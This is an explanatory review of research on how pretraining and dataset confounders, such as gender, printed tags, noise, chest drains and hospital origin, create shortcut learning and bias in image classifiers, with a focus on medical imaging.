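Suppose the test set has 1,000 women and 1,000 men without eyebags, and the model wrongly predicts eyebags for 100 of the women and 560 of the men. The difference in false alarm rates is 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.46. A negative value means the rate is higher for men, and 0 means the rates are equal.

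This measures persistence at the prediction level but is not an overlay test, because the men and women in the pictures are different people and may differ in more than gender. Wang and Russakovsky reduced this problem by leaving out attributes that look different on men and women. They also compared differently pretrained networks on the same pictures.

### When a gender-trained network increased the bias

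The team trained a network from scratch to classify faces as male or female so that it would have a strong gender feature. They also trained three control networks to detect hats, bangs and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four networks on each of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 target pictures.

The gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but more biased than all three controls for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags).

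The gender-trained network had the largest gap for four of the 11 attributes, but this is weak evidence by itself. If all four networks were equally prone to bias, it would still have the largest gap for about three. The better evidence is that the effect of pretraining varied with three factors in ways that make sense.

### Correlation, salience and the number of target pictures

The correlation level is the share of women among the target pictures that have the attribute:

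correlation level = women with the attribute / (women with the attribute + men with the attribute)

When the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, a level of 50% means gender doesn't help predict the attribute. At 20%, four out of five people with the attribute are men, so a network can lower its training error by using gender.

Salience is how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. To measure it, the team trained a network on pictures in which the two always coincided, so that it could use either one, and then tested it on pictures with every combination of the two. If the network's score separated the genders with an AUC of 0.90 but separated faces with and without eyebags with an AUC of only 0.60, gender would be more salient by 0.30. Eyeglasses are more salient than gender, and a slightly open mouth is less salient.

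A regression on the 11 attributes, each at its natural correlation level and again at 80%, gave an effect of 2.19 for correlation (95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). Gender pretraining mattered more when gender helped to predict the attribute and when gender was easier to detect than the attribute. The intervals are wide and the two factors have different scales, so the larger figure for correlation doesn't mean that it matters more than salience. If the salience result also holds for X-rays, watermarks learned in pretraining are a concern, because bright printed characters are probably easier to detect than a faint patch of pneumonia.

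The third factor is the number of target pictures, which the team varied from 16 to about 130,000. For earrings, the gender-trained and control networks reached about the same level of bias at around 512 pictures. For eyebags, which are less salient and more strongly correlated with gender, this took around 4,096. The paper charts only these two attributes in this way, so neither number is a general threshold.

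At these points the choice of pretraining no longer affects the bias, but some bias can remain because the target dataset contains its own correlation with gender. On small datasets, networks trained from scratch were less biased than pretrained ones but also less accurate.

More target data did not always reduce the effect of pretraining. In a second experiment, Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise outdoor parks, then fine-tuned both on everyday scenes from COCO, chosen so that the objects strongly predicted the gender of the people. The difference in bias between the two networks was larger with 10,000 target pictures than with 1,000. They suggest that the dataset was so skewed that the network kept benefiting from the correlation. When the objects predicted gender less strongly, the choice of pretrained network made no difference.

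### Correcting the target dataset

The team next tested whether a developer could reduce bias by changing the target data. They used networks that people download, including MoCo, which was trained on unlabeled pictures. They set the correlation level for eyebags to 20% in the test set and varied it in the 1,024 target pictures.

They changed the level in two ways: by collecting different pictures, and by keeping the same pictures but giving some of them more weight. For example, with 100 women and 400 men who have eyebags, the level is 100 / 500 = 20%. Counting each of those women 1.71 times raises it to 171 / 571, or about 30%, and counting each 2.67 times raises it to 40%.

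These are the results for MoCo:

| Correlation level in the target data | AUC, different pictures | Difference, different pictures | AUC, reweighted | Difference, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered the AUC by 0.03. Reweighting helped less, probably because it repeats the same few women instead of adding new examples. With only 128 target pictures, reducing the gap required larger changes.

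The correction also worked on COCO, though less consistently. A network pretrained on pictures of places detected chairs with an AUC of 0.84 and a difference of −0.024. Raising the correlation level from 20% to 40% left the AUC unchanged and shrank the difference to −0.002.

These results show that better target data can reduce a model's bias, whatever its source, but not how much of the removed bias came from pretraining. Nobody had trained MoCo to recognise gender, while eyebags were associated with men in the uncorrected target pictures. Some of the original gap of −0.46 must have come from those pictures, and the correction would have reduced that part even in a network with no inherited bias.

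Wang and Russakovsky also tested how well fine-tuning teaches a feature that pretraining left out. If the task is to detect light hair, one network might have been pretrained only on blond hair and another only on brown. They compared 12 such pairs after fine-tuning on equal numbers of both types. With 128 fine-tuning pictures, a network's AUC on the type missing from its pretraining was 0.124 lower than that of a network pretrained on that type. With 1,024 pictures, the gap was 0.036. The influence of pretraining again faded with more data, but this experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning removes an unwanted feature, which is a different problem.

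### Why bias can survive balanced data

Salman and colleagues found that bias can persist even when nothing in the target dataset supports it. Wang and Russakovsky reached a different conclusion, and they think the likely reason is that Salman's team froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square results, but the bias linking men with old age survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces.

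The amount of data can't explain this by itself, since 10,000 pictures is more than twice the 4,096 at which pretraining stopped mattering for eyebags. The task may be part of the reason. Wang and Russakovsky excluded CelebA's "Young" attribute because youth looks different on men and women, so their experiments left out the kind of attribute for which gender is hardest to ignore. Their gender-trained network had also learned only to recognise gender, whereas Salman's had learned the link between gender and age that the team later tested.

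The length of training may matter too. Salman and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the 10,000 faces in batches of 1,024, which is only about 200 weight updates. They used the same training settings for all the face experiments, while Wang and Russakovsky tried combinations of five learning rates and four levels of weight decay and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Repeating the age experiment with longer training would show whether the bias was hard to remove or the network hadn't trained for long enough.

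A bigger difference is whether the target pictures contain the feature. Wang and Russakovsky's face datasets included both men and women, so training could correct a wrong use of gender. CIFAR-10 probably has few pictures that would correct a response to yellow circles or fences. Both biases survived full fine-tuning on its 50,000 training pictures, about 12 times as many as the 4,096 used for eyebags.

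### Why the correction does not reach an unknown watermark

To move the correlation level from 20% to 30%, a developer has to know which pictures show women. CelebA labels this, but a medical dataset rarely has a label for every kind of printed text. If a few X-rays carry a watermark that nobody has noticed, the developer can't calculate its correlation with the disease or choose weights to correct it.

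If no X-ray in the target dataset has the watermark, the correlation level is undefined, because it is the fraction of watermarked X-rays with the disease, which is 0 / 0. Reweighting can't help, because there are no watermarked X-rays to give more weight. The developer would have to add the watermark to some X-rays, which they would only do if they already suspected it.

When a watermark is absent from the fine-tuning data, no counterexamples discourage the network from relying on it. The regression found that pretraining matters less when the inherited feature has a weaker correlation with the target label, but gender was visible throughout the face datasets. A weak correlation there means that the dataset includes many counterexamples, such as women with eyebags, which discourage the network from relying on gender. The finding therefore doesn't show that an absent watermark is harmless,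 even though it has no correlation with the label.

Correcting for gender also leaves other features uncorrected and may strengthen some of them, as happened with backgrounds and nearby objects in the UrbanCars experiments. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that a real task is likely to involve many biases and that corrections for them may conflict.

### A parallel in language models

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested more directly what happens when the target data doesn't contain the feature. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on two tasks, identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and flagging toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

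Changing the pretrained model had little effect on bias in the occupation task. After researchers reduced the links between pronouns and occupations in RoBERTa's word representations, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" rather than "she". Even a model that started from random weights had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The share of women in each occupation in the target data explained far more of the bias than the pretrained model did.

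This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's view that the target dataset matters most, but their remedy did not work here. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). They suggest that balancing the numbers doesn't change how people write about men and women, so other words still indicate gender.

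In the toxic-comment experiment, the team removed every comment that mentioned an identity term, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. RoBERTa's pattern of bias across the terms stayed almost the same (0.93), whereas a model without pretraining lost it (0.09). The team suspects that RoBERTa had learned from web text to associate some of these words with abuse. If so, the association survived fine-tuning on data that never used the words, and a response to Chinese characters might likewise survive fine-tuning on X-rays that contain none.

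The comparison has two weaknesses. A correlation measures whether the same terms remain the most affected, not whether the bias has shrunk. The model without pretraining was also a much worse classifier (67.4% accuracy before the removal, compared with 94.3% for RoBERTa), so part of the contrast may come from its poor performance.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with BERT, an older language model. Balancing the biographies made no difference here either, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect. They then looked for words that BERT represents much like "he" or "she", removed the top 75 from the biographies and fine-tuned the model again. The bias fell for every occupation. The removal worked because the team knew the bias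 concerned gender and could search for related words, whereas someone who doesn't suspect a watermark wouldn't know what to search for.

Corrections can also survive fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task can reduce its bias on another, even after its last layer is replaced and it is fine-tuned on the second task without further correction. Steed and colleagues had less success when they edited the word representations directly, so the method of correction may matter.

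### Ownership marks that faded or survived

Developers design ownership watermarks to last, so cases where they fade help show what can weaken a feature. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier design that trains a network to give chosen labels to a secret set of abstract images. They trained a second watermark into the same network, then fine-tuned it for ten more epochs. Across three image tasks, accuracy on the first secret set fell from about 100% to 57% on average, while accuracy on the second was still 82%.

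Fine-tuning is only partly responsible for the fall, because training in the second mark can also damage the first. In a related test without the ten extra passes, accuracy on the first set stayed at 98% for two of the three tasks but dropped to 49% for the third. Still, further training can weaken a response that a developer planted on purpose, even if none of the training pictures directly contradict it.

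The team's own design builds the mark into the network during its first training, so that ordinary classification depends on it. They report that the mark survives both fine-tuning and transfer to new labels, and that attempts to remove it ruin the network's normal accuracy before they succeed. Overlap with useful features may have protected the gender bias in the age experiment in a similar way.

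### Which layers encode a shortcut

A developer who trains only the later layers can't remove a feature that the network encodes in the earlier ones. In October 2025, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* measured where several networks pretrained on ImageNet encode shortcuts that they learn during fine-tuning. In one test, the researchers blended a handwritten digit into the top left corner of each CIFAR-10 picture, and the digit almost always matched the picture's class. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on these pictures mislabelled 25.3% of test pictures with random digits. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on pictures with random digits mislabelled 4.3%, so the shortcut raised the error rate by 21 percentage points.

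To divide this 21-point difference in error between layers, the researchers split each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on matching digits and the rest on random ones. Suppose the error falls from 25.3% to 15.3% when the early blocks learn from random digits and the later ones from matching digits. The early blocks' share in encoding the shortcut is then 10 of the 21 points.

In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digit. In ResNet-18, the largest share (46%) came from the fourth block. When the shortcut was gender in CelebA faces, the fifth block accounted for about 60% in all four architectures. A simple corner pattern like the digit can therefore be encoded in much earlier blocks than a complex feature like gender. If inherited watermark detectors are also encoded early, training only the last few layers of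 a transformer would not change them. The study did not test this, because its shortcuts came from the fine-tuning data.

The last layer accounted for most of the loss of useful features (76% to 81% in the digit test), which helps explain why retraining that layer can be an effective remedy. The researchers also tried raising and lowering the learning rate in particular blocks. Their measurements partly predicted which changes would reduce the shortcut, but the pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that the researchers advise against a single recipe.

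Together, the experiments support the following conditions, although most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs and faces rather than medical images:

| Condition | Effect on the inherited response | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All weights train, not just the last layer | Weakens it, often without removing it | Fairly strong: a planted square, with a clean comparison and many target datasets |
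| The feature appears equally often in every target class | Weakens it and can remove it if all weights train | Mixed: removed the response to a planted square but not to gender |
| The feature is absent from the target dataset | Leaves much of it in place | Moderate: tests with circles and fences, a mathematical argument and a parallel in language models |
| The feature predicts the label in the target dataset | Strengthens it | Moderate: 11 face attributes, with a wide margin of error |
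| The feature is easier to detect than the real signs | Strengthens it | Moderate: the same 11 attributes |
| The target dataset is larger | Usually weakens it | Moderate: two face attributes, with the opposite result on one very skewed dataset |
| The new task needs the same units | Protects it | Weak: an inference from gender in faces and from ownership marks |
| Training is longer or uses a higher learning rate | Probably weakens it | Weak: calculations and small text models |
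| The feature is more common in the source dataset | No clear effect | Weak: one experiment with a planted square |

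## Does the pretraining dataset change which shortcuts a medical imaging model learns?

Pretraining might also affect which new shortcuts a network learns from the target dataset. Suppose two hospitals fine-tune different pretrained networks on the same X-rays, in which a printed tag correlates with disease. If only one network learns to rely on the tag, its pretraining may have made it more likely to learn that kind of shortcut, even if it had no detector for that tag before fine-tuning.

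In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of pretraining data by adding misleading cues to medical images and fine-tuning networks that started from ImageNet, RadImageNet or random weights. RadImageNet contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images, but no X-rays.

### A taxonomy of confounders

The team calls these cues confounders, meaning properties of an image that go along with the label without being signs of the disease. Their taxonomy, MICCAT, sorts confounders by where they come from:

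| Level | Type | Examples | Tested in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Sex, age, race | Patient gender, as a stand-in for anatomy |
| Patient | Anatomical | Differences between bodies or organs, variations of a disease | Only through gender |
| Environment | External | Hospital devices, tags on the image | A tag near the upper left corner |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, differences in brightness between machines | Denoising and added noise |

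The taxonomy separates demographic from anatomical confounders because a demographic label is often a proxy for a physical trait. For example, a model that seems to use ethnicity in photographs of skin may be using skin colour, and a developer who knows this can better target the correction. An image watermark would be an external confounder.

### Moving the artefact to the healthy patients

In the main tasks, the networks had to detect lung masses in chest X-rays (248 images for training and validation) and in CT scans (500 images). The team altered between 0% and 100% of the images with a mass by adding a tag, adding noise or denoising them, and left the images without a mass unaltered. The noise and denoising were too slight to see. To test gender as a shortcut, they used 400 X-rays and a different finding, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and chose the patients so that women were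 more likely to have it.

They then tested each network on familiar and shifted data. The familiar data had the same link between artefact and disease as the training data. In the shifted data, every healthy image had the artefact and no diseased image did. A network that relies on the artefact does well on the familiar data and badly on the shifted data.

On familiar data, the ImageNet and RadImageNet networks had similar AUCs. These are their AUCs on the shifted CT scans:

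| Artefact | Source dataset | Artefact on no training images | Artefact on all training images with a mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Denoising | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Denoising | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.02 is much worse than guessing and means the network ranked images almost entirely by the tag. RadImageNet gave little protection in the tag test, where its AUC of 0.22 was still far below chance. Its advantage was much larger with denoising.

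The right-hand column shows an extreme case, in which the artefact predicts the label perfectly, so using the mass instead would not improve the network's training accuracy. The first denoising figure for ImageNet is an AUC of only 0.70, compared with 0.84 in the tag test, even though that network was fine-tuned without any denoised scans. Denoising the healthy scans apparently raised their scores although nothing in the target data linked denoising with disease, which suggests that some of the sensitivity came from pretraining.

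RadImageNet networks were also more robust to the tag, denoising and gender shortcuts in X-rays. The gap was smaller for gender, apparently about 0.12 on average, but still statistically significant. Juodelyte and colleagues found similar results with three other convolutional networks but did not test transformers.

### Which source dataset made the difference

On the CT task, performance on shifted data fell about as much for networks trained from random weights as for those pretrained on ImageNet. So ImageNet pretraining left the networks about as vulnerable to shortcuts as no pretraining, while RadImageNet pretraining made them less vulnerable.

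The randomly initialised networks hadn't learned the task on X-rays. About 70% of the X-rays had no mass, and the networks tended to predict "no mass" every time, which made them seem unaffected by the artefacts.

The team suggests that ImageNet networks learn to use letters because letters help to recognise classes such as "computer keyboard", while RadImageNet networks learn to ignore tags that have no consistent link with a diagnosis. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, a network pretrained on CT scans may already have useful features for lung tissue, so fine-tuning would depend less on the artefact. This can't fully explain the results, because RadImageNet also helped with X-rays, which it doesn't contain.

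The RadImageNet networks also trained for longer, averaging 141 epochs (passes through the data) compared with 72 for the ImageNet networks. Training stopped when performance on the validation images had not improved for 30 epochs. The ImageNet networks may have stopped sooner because they had learned the shortcut, which also worked on the validation images. But the difference in training time could itself have contributed to the gap.

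### Noise in X-rays

RadImageNet lost its advantage when the artefact added to X-rays was Poisson noise, the grain that appears because a limited number of photons reach the detector. Both networks relied heavily on this noise, and their charted AUCs on shifted X-rays fell similarly. In CT scans, the RadImageNet network was still more robust to noise.

The same physical noise looks different in X-rays and CT scans. In an X-ray, it changes each pixel independently. A CT scan is computed from many X-ray measurements taken at different angles, so the noise appears as streaks. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers added independent noise to each pixel of the CT scans. RadImageNet kept its advantage, so the type of noise alone doesn't explain the X-ray result.

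However, CT scans already contain noise, so the network in this test had to tell more noise from less. The team therefore also tested X-rays with two different levels of noise. Both networks relied less on this weaker cue, but on X-rays the RadImageNet network still did no better than the ImageNet one.

Juodelyte and colleagues think this is because RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so a network pretrained on it doesn't learn X-ray features that are robust to this kind of grain. If so, "medical" is too broad a category for choosing a source dataset, since pretraining on one kind of scan may not protect against an artefact in another.

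### What image frequency means

Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, investigated why networks pretrained on ImageNet pick up noise and denoising so easily. Their explanation depends on image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image.

In a row of four pixels with the values (10, 10, 20, 20), brightness changes once. This is a low-frequency pattern, like the gradual shading across a lung. In (10, 20, 10, 20), brightness changes at every pixel. This is a high-frequency pattern, like grain or very fine print. The Fourier transform splits any image into wave patterns of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. Blurring mostly removes the high frequencies.

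The team measured how strong each frequency ω is in an image X by adding up its strength over all directions φ:

PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ

Here F is the Fourier transform, and PSD stands for power spectrum density. They applied the same formula to a network's gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter, so the gradients for all the pixels form an image. If that image has strong high frequencies, fine detail has a large effect on the loss.

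Suppose an artefact adds the grain (1, −1, 1, −1) to four pixels. The change in the loss is approximately the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient:

| Network | Gradients for the four pixels | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to low frequencies | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0 |
| Sensitive to high frequencies | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 |

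Before fine-tuning, only the second network responds to the grain, so if the grain predicts the label, fine-tuning just has to connect that response to the right class.

Lu and colleagues call the frequency content of the gradients the network's learning priority. This name is slightly too strong, because the measurement shows which patterns the network is sensitive to at one moment. That it will learn those patterns first can only be inferred.

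They found that a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while one pretrained on RadImageNet was more sensitive to low ones. Fine-tuning moved both towards higher frequencies but largely preserved the difference, as one would expect if the early layers change little. The planted noise and denoising mainly affected middle and high frequencies, so they matched the ImageNet network's sensitivity better.

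The researchers planted an artefact in one class for each task, adding noise to lung CT scans and denoising knee MRI scans. Each task had 375 training images. Networks pretrained on either source dataset performed competitively on data that resembled the training data, but the ImageNet network did much worse when the artefact moved to the other class.

### Editing the source images

Two source datasets differ in many ways, so a match between frequencies and shortcuts could be a coincidence. Lu and colleagues therefore edited the source images and pretrained the network again.

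First, they tried to make RadImageNet behave more like ImageNet. They set every frequency in each image to the same strength, then restored the image's original average brightness and contrast. Most images have much stronger low frequencies than high ones, so this gives fine detail far more weight. A network pretrained on the edited images was no longer insensitive to high frequencies, and it picked up the shortcut during fine-tuning.

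They then made the opposite change to ImageNet by removing the high frequencies from its photographs. The resulting network had a learning priority similar to that of the original RadImageNet network and resisted the shortcuts about as well or better.

This is the strongest evidence in the two studies that the source dataset affects which shortcuts a network learns later, because the target datasets stayed the same and each edit to the source changed the result in the predicted direction. However, frequency sensitivity may not be the only reason. An image with all frequencies equally strong looks very unlike a normal scan, so the network may have learned fewer useful medical features from the edited RadImageNet and relied on the artefact as a result.

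A network pretrained on filtered ImageNet resists high-frequency shortcuts because it has a limited ability to use fine detail. This limitation could also make it worse at any diagnosis that depends on fine texture.

Frequency shortcuts also occur outside medical scans and convolutional networks. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found them in a vision transformer trained on natural images. A transformer could even use frequency shortcuts that a ResNet-18 had learned, which suggests that the data matter more than the network's design.

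### Dataset size, number of classes and colour

ImageNet and RadImageNet also differ slightly in size, with 1.2 million and 1 million training images respectively, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021) compared nine source datasets and found that larger ones did not necessarily give better performance, but it did not measure reliance on shortcuts.

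The number of classes is harder to rule out as an explanation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and RadImageNet has 165. Distinguishing 1,000 classes, many of them similar, may force a network to use fine detail. When Lu's team removed the fine detail from ImageNet, they also had to merge its classes into three (living things, artefacts and everything else), because the network could no longer separate similar ones. The greater robustness could therefore come from having fewer classes. Pretraining on unfiltered ImageNet with the same three classes would have separated the two explanations.

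The RadImageNet edit avoids this problem because it merged no classes and used the same grey scans, yet the network still became more vulnerable. A network can therefore learn these shortcuts without colour or a large number of classes, although both could still contribute to the difference between the original datasets. The editing experiments covered only noise and denoising, so they don't explain the results for tags or gender.

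A newer experiment with everyday photographs has tighter controls. Earlier work had found that image encoders retain traces of the camera and of image compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, then made several versions of the dataset. The share of pictures in each class that used the assigned setting ranged from 10% to 100%, and the rest used a random setting. In another version, the share was zero.

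A simple classifier could barely identify the compression settings from the pretrained network's output when class and compression were not linked. As the link became stronger, the classifier identified them more accurately, and compression interfered more with recognising objects. The dataset versions had the same pictures and classes, so dataset size, number of classes and colour can't explain the difference.

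The stronger link also made resizing, camera make and lens aperture easier to predict from the network's output, though the team had changed none of these. Training on one invisible cue thus made the network more sensitive to others, which is a clear example of a general readiness to pick up such cues. However, Stojnić and colleagues measured this on object recognition with frozen networks. They did not fine-tune the networks on a medical task to see whether they learned new shortcuts faster.

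The same pattern appeared with captions instead of class labels. The team trained CLIP-type networks on three sets of 6.4 million web pictures, in which the correlation between topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The set with the strongest correlation produced the most interference. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, also has a stronger natural link between class and compression than the standard version (0.067 compared with 0.047), and networks pretrained on it were more sensitive. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two versions also differ in size and number of classes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's transformer was trained on ImageNet-21k.

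### Medical foundation models and self-supervised pretraining

Comparable tests on recent medical foundation models are hard to find. Most studies measure how well a model works at other hospitals or on patients with a known confounder, without planting an artefact in the target data.

Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, started with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and gave it a second round of pretraining on 100,000 medical images. Most of the networks used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. He then fine-tuned each one on chest X-rays from one US institution and tested it on X-rays from others. These are the average AUCs:

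| Second round of pretraining | Same institution (US) | Hanoi | San Juan (Spain) | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Chest X-rays, with labels | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.895 | 0.751 |
| Chest X-rays, self-supervised | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| Chest CT scans, self-supervised | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| Retinal scans, self-supervised | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |

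Only pretraining on chest X-rays helped. This agrees with the X-ray noise result, where pretraining on other kinds of scan gave no protection. A network with a higher AUC at another hospital may rely less on shortcuts, or may just be better at the diagnosis, and the study doesn't separate the two.

All the networks in the table began with ImageNet weights, which is common. *DINO-MX* (2025) notes that a significant share of medical foundation models rely on weights from models trained on natural images. A developer who chooses a medical model to avoid ImageNet's shortcuts may therefore still inherit some of them.

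Medical pretraining can also teach shortcuts. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. A model can therefore recognise treated patients by the tube. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with medical text. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients who had it also had a drain. They gained 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of how well high scores single out the sick patients, adjusted for how rare the disease is.

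The team used the models without further training, so fine-tuning can't have taught them to use the drain. But patients with and without drains may also differ in how visible the pneumothorax is. An overlay test, which adds a drain to an otherwise identical X-ray, would show whether the drain itself affects the models' predictions.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined one of the six models more closely. They froze MedCLIP's image network and trained simple classifiers on its output to detect pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. An earlier network they cite, trained on the same collection of X-rays, had AUCs of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. MedCLIP's smaller gap might mean that it relies less on drains, but the two studies differed in too many ways to attribute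 this to pretraining. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five healthy patients' X-rays that the team inspected, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain".

Self-supervised training on chest X-rays may make chest drains especially easy for a model to detect. RAD-DINO, which learned from chest X-rays without text or labels, does well on tasks involving lines and tubes. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that RAD-DINO's training encourages features that follow long, continuous curves. These features help a model check tube placement, but they could also make the drain an easy shortcut for pneumothorax. Nobody appears to have tested whether RAD-DINO learns this shortcut faster than a network pretrained on photographs.

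Some medical shortcuts are themselves signs of disease. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a chosen disease to a chest X-ray without changing the rest of the patient's anatomy. They found that foundation models and models trained for several diagnoses frequently use signs of one disease to predict another. Filtering out text or high-frequency noise would not prevent this, because the misleading cue is a finding the model also needs to recognise.

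## What are the risks for diagnosis when many models share one pretrained base?

A flaw in a popular pretrained network could affect every classifier built on it, across many diseases, whereas a shortcut in one hospital's classifier does damage only where that classifier is used. Developers who build on the flawed network might not notice the problem, because a shortcut can raise a test score.

### How a stamp can produce a good test score

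Take a dataset of 500 patients with a disease and 500 without it. Suppose 80% of the diseased patients' images have a stamp in the corner, perhaps because the ward that treats the sickest patients stamps its films. Only 20% of the healthy patients' images have one. A classifier that uses nothing but the stamp, and labels every stamped image as diseased, gets these results:

| Patients | Stamped | Not stamped | Correct answers |
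|---|---|---|---|
| 500 diseased | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 healthy | 100 | 400 | 400 |

A model that labels patients as ill only when their images carry a stamp might be right about 800 of 1,000 patients at one hospital, or 80%. It would also score about 80% on new images from that hospital, because the link between stamp and disease is the same. At a clinic that never stamps its images, it would label every patient as healthy and miss every case of disease. If only 5% of that clinic's patients were ill, the model's accuracy there would be 95%, which would look like an improvement.

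A real classifier would probably combine the stamp with signs of the disease. Suppose a cloudy area also appears in 80% of the diseased patients' images and 20% of the healthy ones, independently of the stamp within each group. The probability of disease in this dataset then depends on both:

| Image | Probability using both | Probability using the cloudy area alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, stamped | 0.94 | 0.80 |
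| Cloudy, not stamped | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Clear, stamped | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clear, not stamped | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Using the stamp raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.90, so a developer comparing the two classifiers would choose the one that uses it. At the clinic without stamps, that classifier gives every cloudy image a probability of 0.50. If the doctors there follow up only patients with a probability above 0.6, they will miss every case. The other classifier would have found 80% of them.

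### Shortcuts that came from clinical data

The pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals is a real example of this problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

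Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. On Mount Sinai's films alone, the combined network's AUC was 0.805, compared with 0.802 for a network trained only on those films. On NIH films alone, it was 0.733, compared with 0.750 for a network trained only on those. The combined network had the highest AUC of the three on the Indiana films, but these included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences are uncertain. The shortcut clearly made the test score misleading, but it is unclear whether it made the network worse than the other two.

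The team then selected groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the network's score rose on its own test set but not in Indiana.

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of the same problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that many developers had trained them on datasets in which the positive and negative films came from different sources. A classifier could then score well just by recognising the source. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital doesn't always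 expose a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. If the new hospital also stamps the films of its sickest patients, the classifier in the stamp example would still do well.

The clinical data alone can explain both shortcuts, so neither study shows that a model inherited its shortcut from general pretraining, even though Zech's network started from ImageNet weights. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared ways to reduce shortcut learning in chest X-rays and eye scans. It found that a model's reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the training data linked the shortcut to the disease.

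### Classifying lung disease without the lungs

All these experiments began with a suspected shortcut, such as the hospital. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used a method that doesn't require one. They removed the part of the image a doctor would need and measured how well a classifier still did. Their main dataset was 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest, labelled for five conditions. They trained only the last block and classification layer of a DenseNet121 pretrained on ImageNet.

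Networks still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74 even when the team blacked out the whole rectangle around the lungs in both the training and test X-rays. A simple model using only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.60.

This result shows that the rest of the film contains information about the label, but a network trained on complete films might not use it. The team therefore also took networks trained on complete films and tested them on films with parts removed. For all five conditions, the networks did better on films without lungs than on films cut down to the exact outline of the lungs.

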